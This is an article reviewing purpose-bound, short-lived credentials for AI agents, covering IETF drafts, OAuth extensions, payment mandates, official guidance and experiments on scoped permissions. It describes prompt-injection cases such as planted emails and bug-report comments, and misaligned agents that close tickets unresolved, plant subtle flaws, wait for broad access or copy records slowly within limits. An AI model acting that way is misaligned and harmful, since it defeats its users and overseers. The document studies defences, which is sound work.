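Even permissions that match a declared purpose exactly cover only the calls that a service can see. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning each user request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the agent's tools. It states that the certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the returned data will fit the purpose.

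### The argument for a limit on damage

The case for purpose-bound credentials rests on five premises:

1. Someone other than the agent sets the purpose.
2. That person fixes it before the agent reads untrusted content.
3. The issuer translates it into a tight scope, with little beyond what the task needs.
4. Services check every call against the scope.
5. The harm in question lies outside the scope.

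It follows that the agent can't do that harm with this credential. The last two premises are enough to show this, because even a badly written scope blocks whatever lies outside it. The first three are reasons to expect that most serious harms will lie outside the scope, so the argument gets weaker if one of them fails. If a service skips the check, or the harm lies inside the scope, the credential gives no protection against that harm.

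### A hijacked agent

If a hijacked agent writes its own declaration, the outsider steering it effectively declares the purpose. Checking the agent's role would not help, because a support agent's role always allows it to claim that it is handling a complaint. The issuer should therefore take the purpose from the user's authenticated request. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and checks the effects of each tool call against the request just before the call runs. The paper tested versions of the system with parts removed on 1,167 paired cases and attributed most of the security gain to this check.

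It also helps to set the purpose early, because a malicious comment on a bug report can't change a purpose the manager has already set. But the billing agent may discover halfway through that the fault is in another repository and ask for access to it. By then it has read the comment, which may have influenced the request, so someone other than the agent should decide whether to grant it.

Material stored in an agent's memory can also influence its declared purpose, even if the agent makes the declaration before reading anything new. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent's actions come to differ from what its user meant to authorise. In one route, called authority promotion, an agent stores something from a web page and later treats it as an instruction from the user. A page that the agent read on Monday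 could then influence Tuesday's declaration.

Translating a request into a precise scope is hard even for everyday tasks. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. She doesn't say whether the limit applies to the listed fare or the final charge, whether she would accept a connecting flight, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies. An attacker can exploit anything the scope leaves open. If the issuer records only the route and date, for instance, a banner recommending business class can steer the agent into buying it.

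*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that an authorisation decision rests on an unverified estimate of what the user wants. It also cites an argument, based on Rice's theorem about what computers can decide, that no general method can verify that an agent's behaviour has a property such as serving the user's intent. A bank that checks whether one payment is for $100 avoids this problem because it examines a single request and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. But the bank is then enforcing a rule that somebody wrote, and the rule may be wrong.

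Checking every call is difficult. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, finds that common agent frameworks by default treat a tool's availability as authorisation to use it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that one action can trigger effects in other tools, agents and services, each of which would need its own check.

Each check can also be correct on its own and still miss the problem. In one version of Alice's booking, a planning agent keeps to the morning departure and a second agent picks an economy ticket listed at $235. The booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without knowing her budget, and she pays $263. Wu and colleagues propose combining all the user's conditions and checking them again when one agent hands work to another. For Alice, the most important check is of the final charge, just before payment.

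The fifth premise, that the harm lies outside the scope, often holds for a hijacked agent. The attacker didn't choose the agent's task and usually wants something the task doesn't require, such as a payment to a different account or the records of customers who have no open ticket. But attackers can choose which agents to target, and some tasks permit what they want. For example, an attacker who wants card numbers could target an agent that is allowed to change a shop's payment code.

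The best defense against a hijacked agent that does harm within its scope is to check where the details of an action came from. Surapani and colleagues describe two records that a decision should draw on, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives an example in which a search tool can use text from any web page, but a tool that sends email may require arguments that come from the user's request, verified results or explicit approval. Even if a support agent is allowed to send email, this rule would block a message to an address the agent found in a stranger's comment. The rule is less useful for the billing agent's code, because the model writes that code itself after reading the whole bug report, including the malicious comment.

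### A misaligned agent

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem". This is fair for out-of-scope actions, because a code host that blocks an agent from deleting the payroll repository does so whatever the agent's motive. But the rest of the argument is much weaker for a misaligned agent.

A person who sets the purpose may still rely on the agent's advice about what needs doing. For example, an agent that sorts incoming tickets can influence its next task without writing the declaration. Fixing the purpose before the agent reads untrusted content doesn't help, because the agent itself is the source of the problem. Checking where data came from helps a little. A strict rule would reject an email address that the agent made up, because it has no approved source, but the agent can still misuse addresses that do have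 one.

A loose translation is also more dangerous here, because an agent that works under a scope every day has more chances than an outsider to discover that it is too wide. Wu and colleagues assume a well-meaning user and trustworthy checking software, and attribute the gap to incomplete instructions, corrupted inputs and conditions lost between agents. This list leaves out an agent that deliberately misreads its instructions. Their checks compare each step with the scope as the agent interpreted it, so such an agent would set the standard it is checked against. A scope that the issuer writes independently of the agent avoids this weakness.

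The most serious difficulty is in-scope harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved, which its credential permits. The book assumes that an AI agent has no interests of its own, and explains the failure by saying that no one can write an objective completely. In-scope harm therefore doesn't require a hidden aim. An agent that did have one could do worse, for instance by leaving a subtle flaw in the billing code that looks like an honest mistake. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists five ways that delegated authority fails, one of which is that an instruction can be valid, correctly authorised and correctly carried out, and still violate the person's intent.

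One reply is to put conditions on the result, such as counting a ticket as closed only when the customer confirms it. Another is to divide the work. Tschantz and colleagues concluded in their 2011 report that the difficulty of proving hidden motives justifies rules against conflicts of interest, even when those rules are inefficient. A hospital might forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. A company can let one agent write a code change and require a person or a different system to approve it. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may have the same flaw.

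A misaligned agent can also behave well until it gets a task that grants broad access. Suppose one task in 500 is an emergency repair that needs administrator access, and an agent handles 50 tasks a day. It will get such a task about every ten days. Narrow scopes on the other 499 tasks don't limit what it can do on that one. The company could split emergency repairs into smaller grants, or have a person approve each step that can't be undone. Either change would slow emergency repairs but not the other tasks.

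### Small steps across many tasks

Harm can also build up from tasks that each look harmless. Suppose a support agent may read up to 20 customer records per ticket and handles 200 tickets a day. It can then read 4,000 records a day, enough to copy the records of 100,000 customers in 25 days without making an out-of-scope call. Issuing a new credential for every task makes the buildup harder to notice, because each credential starts with a fresh allowance.

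The natural remedy is to limit how many records the agent can read each day. If each ticket requires about two records, the agent needs around 400 a day. With a limit of 500, copying all 100,000 records would take at least 200 days. The company can't go much lower, because a limit under 400 would block legitimate work. The limit also has to cover all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with separate limits could read 5,000 records a day.

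Some combinations of tasks are dangerous even if the agent makes only a few calls. One task might let an agent add a supplier, and another might let it approve an invoice. An agent given both tasks can invent a supplier and pay it. A rule that whoever adds a supplier may not approve its invoices would prevent this, but a limit on the number of calls would not. Such rules work only for combinations that somebody thought of in advance.

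Wu and colleagues describe related problems within a single workflow, where authority grows a little at each handover between agents or acceptable pieces add up to an unacceptable whole. Across tasks, the issuer has to record what it has granted and to which agent. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main gaps in current systems are limits on such totals and enforcement while the agent is running.

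### What a recorded purpose adds

A declared purpose is worth recording even if nobody could translate it into a tight scope. If the support agent reads 20 records for a ticket that mentions one customer, an auditor who knows the declared purpose has a reason to look closer. Tschantz and colleagues review an older proposal in which a database compares each request with earlier ones that claimed the same purpose and flags those that differ sharply. They think this may be practical, though it can miss violations and raise false alarms.

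This comparison is best at catching a hijacked agent that suddenly starts doing something else. A misaligned agent that keeps every task close to normal will leave normal-looking logs, like the physician who refers only unclear X-rays. A company also can't rely on deterrence, since an agent may not care about getting caught the way a physician would. Detection can still shorten the misuse if the issuer checks the log at each renewal. A yearly audit might not reveal that the agent copied records until months later.

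## How just-in-time access works in specifications and official guidance

Purpose-bound credentials need an issuer that turns a request into a narrow scope and a service that checks every call against that scope. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes both in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish. A *broker* is an issuer that also holds a company's long-lived keys and uses them to make short-lived tokens. Hartman's example is an agent that posts a weekly summary in the engineering channel of Slack, a workplace chat service.

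1. The agent's software proves which program it is and receives a certificate that lasts an hour by default.
2. It sends the broker a signed request that names the service, the action, the channel and the lifetime it wants, in this case 60 seconds. The request also gives a reason ("Post weekly standup summary") and a reference to the user's instruction.
3. A policy component compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It can approve the request, narrow it, refuse it or pass it to a person.
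4. If the request is riskier than usual, someone responsible for the agent gets a notification and has five minutes to answer. Silence counts as refusal. For destructive or administrator-level actions, that person must also confirm with a security key.
5. A separate delivery component takes the company's long-lived key from a vault, creates the 60-second token with it and erases the key from memory.
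6. The agent calls the service, which checks that the token is valid, covers the action and belongs to this agent.
7. The broker logs every stage in a record that neither component can alter. If the log is down, the broker issues nothing.
8. The token expires. The agent can't renew it and has to prove its identity again to get another.

Hartman forbids the policy component from considering an agent's stated reason for a request, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. The reason is logged for investigators, and the component bases its decision on the agent's identity, its past behaviour and the action requested. If the company's rules let the agent post in the engineering channel, it can therefore get a token for any message there, regardless of what the user asked for.

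Splitting the broker in two protects the stored keys from an intruder who takes over the policy component. But that intruder could still sign approvals, and the delivery component would accept them for any agent the intruder controls. The delivery component is the more valuable target because the real keys pass through its memory. Hartman rates its compromise as the design's only critical threat.

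People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Hartman would limit how often an agent may ask and occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious to test the approver's attention. In an emergency, two people acting together can bypass the policy component. That access ends after 30 minutes by default and must be reviewed afterward.

### The first credential

An agent needs an initial credential to request a short-lived one. If that initial credential is a password in a configuration file, the company still has a long-lived secret to protect. Anyone who copies the file can request as many 60-second tokens as the policy allows.

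The usual solution to this *bootstrap problem* is for the platform that runs the software to confirm its identity. This gives the software a *workload identity*, where a workload is any running program. Hartman relies on SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. First, the machine proves its identity to a central server, for example with a statement that a cloud provider signs about each virtual machine it starts. A SPIRE process on the machine then uses the operating system to identify the program making the request and looks for it in a list of registered programs. If the program is listed, it receives a short-lived certificate or token without having stored a secret.

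The issuer has to be careful about which proofs it accepts. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, requires a proof from a platform such as SPIFFE to name the issuer as its recipient, so that nobody can reuse a proof made for another service. The proof must also have an expiry time, and no token may outlive it. Coetzee tightened these rules after an adversarial security review of the design's reference software. Even a perfect proof "establishes identity, not entitlement", so the issuer grants only the overlap between the scope that the agent requests and the scope that policy permits:

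granted scope = requested scope ∩ permitted scope.

The platform can confirm which program is running, but not what input its model has received, so a hijacked billing agent would pass the identity check every time. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes checking the agent's configuration as well. A library inside the application computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's prompt, tools and settings, and the issuer compares it with the one that developers registered. If someone has swapped a tool or rewritten the prompt template, the agent gets no token. However, most prompt templates have blanks for user input and tool results, and Goswami concedes that filling them legitimately is hard to distinguish from prompt injection. The check also doesn't stop a misaligned agent, which can misbehave with its registered prompt and tools.

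Workload identity works best on servers, where the operating system can keep programs apart. A coding agent on a laptop often runs under the developer's own account and may be able to read the developer's saved keys without going through a broker. Hartman lists shared development machines that don't separate programs in this way as a remaining risk. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) notes that developer tools and self-hosted agents can base an identity on "durable local material". This puts long-lived material back on the machine, although it proves only who the agent is and should not grant access by itself.

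### The building blocks

Most of these designs extend OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the screens where users decide whether an app may use their account. After the user approves, an authorization server issues an access token, which the service accepts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012 and has since added extensions. It publishes these specifications as numbered documents called RFCs.

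RFC 8693, from 2020, defines *token exchange*, in which software presents one token and receives another. An agent can use it to trade proof of its identity for a token that works at a single service. The new token can record a chain of delegation, such as agent B acting for agent A, who acts for Alice. But the standard leaves the issuer to decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only.

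Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as `files.read`. RFC 9396 (2023) allows a structured description instead, and one of its examples is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". This is detailed enough for a single transaction, but it doesn't connect the several tokens that a task may need. To fix the double charging, the billing agent might need access to the code host, a test server and the bug tracker. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a "mission", a structured description of the task that a person approves. In an accompanying profile, every token refers to its mission, and whether new tokens are issued depends on the mission's status. The manager could then close the whole task in one place, though tokens already issued would work until they expired or somebody revoked them.

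RFC 9449, published in 2023 and known as DPoP, ties a token to a key pair. The agent keeps the private key and signs a proof for each request that states the web address, the HTTP method and the time. The service checks the proof against the public key recorded in the token, so a stolen token is useless by itself. The signature doesn't cover the content of the request, so a proof made for a $100 payment would still be valid if the amount were changed to $10,000.

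*Macaroons*, which researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a credential without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some data to produce a code that nobody can forge without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier *id*, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*).

To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "only the payments folder", the holder computes

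*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check each restriction. The next holder can add a restriction *c*₂ in the same way but can't remove *c*₁, because that would take *s*₀, which nobody can work out from *s*₁.

Adding a restriction is useful when the billing agent hands part of its work to another agent. It doesn't limit the billing agent itself, which still has *s*₀ and can ignore any restriction it added. To limit the billing agent, software outside the model has to add the restriction and withhold the original. Coetzee applies a similar rule to ordinary signed tokens. If a parent token caps payments at $500 and a derived token specifies only a merchant, the service must still enforce the $500 cap.

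Many older systems, especially databases, accept only a username and password. A secret store such as HashiCorp's Vault can create a new database account when a program requests access, attach a lease to it and delete the account when the lease ends. The database may have no record of the lease, so access ends only when Vault deletes the account. If Vault can't reach the database at that moment, the account remains until a later attempt succeeds. Hartman discourages a cruder version, in which the broker hands over an existing long-lived key and schedules its revocation. If the revocation fails, the agent may keep the key indefinitely.

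Existing standards already cover much of what an agent needs. *AI-Auth* (2026) describes how to apply them to agents and where they leave gaps, without defining a new protocol.

### A token or a proxy

In the Slack example, the agent receives a real token, though only for 60 seconds. The alternative is to send the agent's requests through a *proxy*, which adds the real credential, forwards the request and returns the reply. The agent never receives the credential, so a hijacked agent can't leak it.

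Every request also passes through the proxy, so it can count calls, cap amounts or cut off an agent immediately. It works with services that have no short-lived tokens. But each call takes an extra network trip, the proxy has to parse every service's request format, and an outage stops every agent that depends on it. Hartman recommends using tokens wherever the service can create them and reserving the proxy for services that can't, or that don't support DPoP.

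With tokens, the broker has to accept the limits the service offers. A GitHub app token lasts an hour, so a company that wants to give the billing agent only 15 minutes of access must revoke the token early or put a proxy in front of GitHub.

A proxy doesn't prevent harm within the agent's permissions, such as the code that copies card numbers, unless it recognises the code as malicious. The agent must also identify itself to the proxy, and if it does so with a bearer token, a thief can copy the token and use the proxy in the agent's place. An internet-draft by Sweeney combines several of these protections. Its design hides the underlying OAuth tokens from agents and gives them narrower tokens for specific operations. Revoking an authority also revokes everything derived from it.

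The agent must also have no other way to access the service. If access goes through a proxy, a firewall can block all direct traffic from the agent to the service. An agent that uses a token has to reach the service directly, so Hartman suggests a filter on outgoing traffic that checks for a token from the broker. The company can also search the service's logs for calls missing from the broker's records.

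### Who writes the declaration

Several 2026 proposals define new credentials for agents. They differ mainly in who declares the action and how exactly the credential fixes it.

In Coetzee's design, each token covers one tool, one set of parameters and one target, and lasts for seconds. The issuer puts these details into a standard format and stores their hash in the token. Just before the action, an enforcement point hashes the actual call and refuses it if the hashes differ. The issuer and the enforcement point must format the details identically. Coetzee ranks a mismatch in formatting as the most likely serious flaw, one that would let an attacker bypass the check.

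Coetzee calls this binding a "direct mitigation for goal hijacking". That is true if the hijack happens after the agent has declared its action. But when tokens last only seconds, a hijack is much more likely to happen earlier, while the agent is reading a web page or a bug report. The token then binds the agent to the attacker's action. Only the issuer's policy can still stop that action, and Coetzee leaves it to the policy to cover whether a declared action is wise.

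Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, also has the agent write the declaration, but requires much more detail. Before each action, the agent states its goal, reasoning and confidence. Afterwards, an enforcement component compares the action with the declaration and alerts a person if they differ. Sato wants policy to take the declaration into account, since an action based on a direct human instruction may deserve different treatment from one the agent inferred. But a policy that favors direct instructions gives a hijacked or misaligned agent a reason to claim one falsely, a problem Hartman avoids by ignoring stated reasons. The comparison catches an agent only if its actions contradict its declaration, so an agent that lies consistently will pass.

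In *The Intent Token*, Williams (2026) has the person or organisation that the agent works for make the declaration instead. They sign a class of actions with limits, and a gate checks each action against those terms during a window that lasts 512 seconds by default. In Williams's example, an agent may trade American shares in orders of up to $5 million. Williams writes that the gate would detect "any deviation" from the authorised action. It would detect a $6 million order, but a hijacked agent could still spend $5 million on a share that the attacker wants to sell, if the share is on a permitted exchange.

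*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) describes an envelope in which the issuer signs a list of permitted actions, a set of constraints and a period of validity. The issuer can be the person the agent works for or a trusted registry. The envelope should also state a purpose, such as "Travel booking on behalf of principal", which is used only for audit logs. Kroehl's example for a travel agent allows payments of up to $500 each, ten actions an hour and eight hours of use. If every action were a payment, the agent could spend about $40,000. The example marks the hourly limit as optional, so a service that doesn't recognise it may ignore it, and the envelope then doesn't limit total spending. For stricter control, the issuer can add detailed conditions to each action. A service that can't evaluate those conditions must reject the envelope rather than fall back on the general list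 of actions.

In Goswami's design, developers write the declaration in advance by registering each workflow and its steps. At run time, the library tracks which step the agent has reached, and the issuer creates a token for that step only. This suits a process that runs the same way every day, but it is awkward for the billing agent because the repair steps aren't known until it has found the bug. Developers can turn workflow tracking off, but they lose some of the protection. They must also register an agent again whenever they change its prompt, tools or settings.

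All six are *internet-drafts*, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and none is a standard. Posting a draft doesn't imply IETF approval, and a draft expires within six months unless someone replaces it. The current draft of Agentic JWT is Goswami (2026), *Secure Intent Protocol*.

| Proposal | What the credential or declaration fixes | Who writes the declaration | Status on 5 December 2026 |
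|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Broker for Agents (Hartman) | Service, action, resource and lifetime | The agent, though its stated reason doesn't count | Individual draft, expired 30 September 2026 |
| Per-transaction tokens (Coetzee) | One tool, its exact parameters and its target | The agent, within the issuer's policy | Individual draft, expires 20 January 2027 |
| Intent Declaration Primitive (Sato) | Goal, reasoning and confidence for one action | The agent | Individual draft, expires 10 December 2026 |
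| Intent Token (Williams) | A class of actions with limits | The person or organisation the agent works for | Individual draft, gives both 3 and 24 December 2026 as expiry dates |
| Agent Authorization Envelope (Kroehl) | Permitted actions, constraints and period | The issuer | Individual draft, expires 10 March 2027 |
| Agentic JWT (Goswami) | One registered agent at one workflow step | Developers, in advance | Individual draft, expires 29 December 2026 |

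A related draft, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), is closer to becoming a standard. It defines short-lived tokens that carry the details of a request from one internal service to the next. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and in August 2026 it had the group's consensus and was waiting for a write-up before the next stage of review. The draft isn't specific to agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed an extension for them, but this individual draft expired on 23 November.

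These drafts are specifications, so they describe intended behavior without measuring how many attacks a finished system would stop or how much legitimate work it would block. They have also had little testing. Goswami built a prototype in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software, and reports that it blocked every threat request, but left the full results for a later journal paper. Williams developed the latest revision over eight rounds of research, with xAI's language model Grok as the peer reviewer, and still lists two questions that need production data. Kroehl's envelope comes from a system in use since March 2026, which shows that it can be run but not that it prevents harm.

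### Payment mandates

Shopping is the clearest case of a purpose that software can partly enforce, because a payment has an exact amount and a named recipient. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google introduced in 2025, records the user's wishes in signed documents called *mandates*. An open mandate sets limits, such as a budget and which cards the agent may use, so the agent can buy something while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for one completed checkout. The card networks and the merchant's payment processor also receive the payment mandate, so they can check it too.

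Suppose a user asks an agent to buy blue running shoes for up to €120 from either of two shops. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit who receives the money and which card the agent uses, while its *Checkout Mandate* can limit the merchant and the items in the basket. The Checkout Mandate also contains a hash of the checkout details that the merchant signed, so the hash no longer matches if anyone changes the basket afterwards.

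Mastercard has released a similar specification, Verifiable Intent, as open source. It links signed credentials from the credential provider to the user and then to the agent. According to the project's description, software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the payment takes place, while the product's name, brand and colour are only for information. In the shoe example, a charge of €180 or a payment to a third shop would fail, but a €110 payment for red sandals to one of the two approved shops would pass these checks.

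A list of permitted items can close part of this gap if it identifies the shoes by the shop's product code, which software can compare exactly. But the user may well leave finding the code to the agent, and a hijacked agent could propose the code for the sandals. The mandate would then authorize the wrong purchase unless the user noticed before signing. A matching code also doesn't show that the shop will send the right shoes.

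In AP2, a payment mandate can permit repeated use, and its expiry time is optional. A reusable mandate with no expiry would give the agent a standing privilege to spend within whatever limits the user set. A user buying a single pair of shoes should want a mandate that works once and expires within a day or so.

### Official guidance

Official advice favours the same pattern of narrow, temporary access, and much of it predates today's agents. In 2020, the US standards institute NIST published a "zero trust" model, in which a program is not trusted just because it is inside a company's network, and the system decides on access to each resource separately. The US cyber agency CISA extended this in 2021 by calling for "Just-In-Time and Just-Enough" access, as quoted by Goswami.

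In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper specifically on AI agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents and asked industry for comments. The paper is an early step towards guidance and doesn't yet set requirements for companies.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The term means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP advises developers to remove unneeded permissions, ask a person to approve high-impact actions and have the systems that receive the model's requests enforce authorisation instead of leaving it to the model. In a second list, published in December 2025 and specific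 to agents, OWASP recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for each task to defend against abuse of identities and privileges.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the best reason for such limits in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, so it advised them to limit the damage a successful injection can do by restricting the model's actions with ordinary software. This supports narrowly scoped credentials more than short-lived ones, because an injection can do harm within seconds.

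Singapore's guidance comes closest to the full idea of a purpose-bound, expiring credential. Kroehl summarises the May 2026 version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity and that its authority be:

- limited in scope, and to a period or session
- impossible to transfer
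- no wider than the permissions of the person who grants it
- part of a clear record of who delegated what.

The framework also includes a case study of the company Terminal 3. Before each cycle of work, a person issues the agent a credential that lists the records it may open, the constraints on its actions and a maximum amount. Kroehl presents the case as independent support for the AAE, which has the same structure. The case shows that a company can use such a credential in real work, but not how often others do. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

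## Experiments on permissions narrowed to the task

An attack on an agent can fail because the model ignores the malicious instruction, or because the model follows it but the service rejects the resulting request. To measure how much harm narrow permissions prevent, experiments have to count these cases separately, because only the second is evidence that the credential worked.

### The same request under four credentials

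Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two outcomes with a method called *paired replay*. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the report to delete the file. The agent reads the report and chooses its next request. The test software freezes that request and submits it four times, restoring the files to the same state before each attempt. Only the authorisation changes:

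- a broad token with no limit on actions or resources
- a scoped token that lists the actions and resources the task permits
- the same scope with DPoP, which ties the token to the agent's private key
- the same scope, checked by a separate program called Open Policy Agent.

For a request *q*, a task *t* and an authorisation *p*, the experiment records *C*(*q*, *t*) as 1 if the request lies outside the task's authority, and *H*(*q*, *p*, *t*) as 1 if the service also executes that request. Both are otherwise 0. The credential can change *H* but not *C*, because the model has already made the request.

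Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each went through 128 scenarios ten times. The scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments.

| Model | Valid decisions after reading the malicious text | Out-of-scope choices | Executed with the broad token | Executed with any scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
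| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
| All five | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

The other 405 out-of-scope choices failed even with the broad token, so the scopes deserve no credit for those.

The zeros follow from the experiment's design. The researcher supplied the scope for each scenario, and a request counts as harmful only if it falls outside that scope. A service that checks requests against the same scope must refuse every harmful one, and any other result would have revealed a bug, as Hagverdiyev also points out. The more informative figure is 1,649, the number of times these models would have done something the user hadn't authorised if the service had let them. The scoped services also refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests, but that is easy when someone has written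 each scope to fit its task.

DPoP did not improve this measure because nobody stole a token, and the hijacked agent could sign its own requests. In separate checks, the DPoP version refused stolen tokens and reused proofs. Open Policy Agent applied the same scope as the plain scoped token and so reached the same decisions, but its requests took 14 to 24 milliseconds instead of about two.

A refusal protects the file but doesn't produce the summary. After each refusal, the model got one more decision. With the plain scoped token, Mistral made a safe choice in 54% of these cases and Qwen3 in all of them, and no second attempt did any harm. But a "safe" choice could mean calling no more tools, so the experiment doesn't show how many users would have got their summary.

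Hagverdiyev also ran a small test in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents work with a mock bank, a Slack workspace, an office suite and a travel service. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, then scores separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. On six tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one. But the model finished the user's task in only five of the runs with the broad token and six of those with the scoped one, and in nine of 24 when there was no attack. In many runs it never reached the malicious text. This is too little evidence to estimate how often scoping would stop an attack.

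In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the service accepted both because this kind of scope did not specify how many payments the user wanted.

### Predicting permissions from the task

A company can't have a researcher write a scope for every task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan tests whether a small language model can choose the permissions from the task description. Noyan used 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs, and trained the model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. The model gives each permission a confidence score, and the issuer grants the permissions that score above a threshold. Riskier permissions have higher thresholds.

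To measure the benefit, Noyan gives each permission a weight. Four high-risk permissions count 3 points each, eight medium-risk ones count 2 and three low-risk ones count 1. An agent with all 15 therefore has

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

| What the issuer grants | Points removed, on average | Points left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0 | 31 | 0% |
| Everything the department may use | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% |
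| Only what the department may use and the model predicts | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Only about half a point of the 4.85 left in the last row was unnecessary. Limits based on an employee's role therefore leave an agent with far more authority than a typical task requires.

Every test task was legitimate, so the 84.4% does not measure a reduction in successful attacks. The score counts every permission removed as a gain, even one the task needed, so an issuer that granted nothing would score 100%.

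However, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, or 23% once the department limits also applied. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, where precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a needed permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that saw only six examples, withheld a needed permission from 11% of tasks but left 1.12 points of unnecessary permissions per task, compared with 0.63 for the small model at the same thresholds.

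Coarse permissions are part of the problem. The permission to read databases made up 34% of the weighted excess, and it covers a public price list as well as everyone's salary. Noyan argues that splitting such permissions would now help more than a better model.

Coarse permissions also made a set of backup rules against dangerous combinations less useful. These rules added nothing while the model was working. When Noyan removed the model and applied the rules to everything a department may use, they cut three departments' points by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. Every agent could read them, so data analysts' tasks failed even when they needed only the web.

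All of this assumes an honest task description, and a corrupted one could lead the model to grant too much.

### Rules written for each request

Several projects restrict the details of each call, such as who may receive an email. An early one was Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe in *Contextual Agent Security*. When a user gives the agent a task, a separate language model writes rules for that task, and ordinary software enforces them. If Alice wants to answer urgent work email, the rules might forbid deletion and allow messages from her to company addresses if the subject contains "urgent". The model that writes the rules receives her request and some facts the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't receive the emails, so an attacker can't influence the rules by sending one.

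Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype called Conseca on 20 tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules and 12.0 with Conseca. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. A fixed rule against any changes also stopped the forwarding, but the agent completed no tasks under that rule.

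Because the rule writer isn't shown emails, it can't determine which actions to allow if Alice says, "Do what my manager's email asks."

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the rules change during the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so a language model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting. An SMT solver, a program that can work out whether one set of logical conditions covers another, then compares the new rules with the old ones. New rules that allow nothing extra take effect immediately, while any that add permissions need explicit approval. Suppose one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the language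 model then proposes a rule allowing this, permission to send email would be an addition, so it would need explicit approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another collection of attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. These changes are also the hardest to judge, because a legitimate request to post on Slack and a malicious request to forward the inbox can both come from an email. Progent can be set to approve every addition to the rules automatically, which would remove the protection that approval provides.

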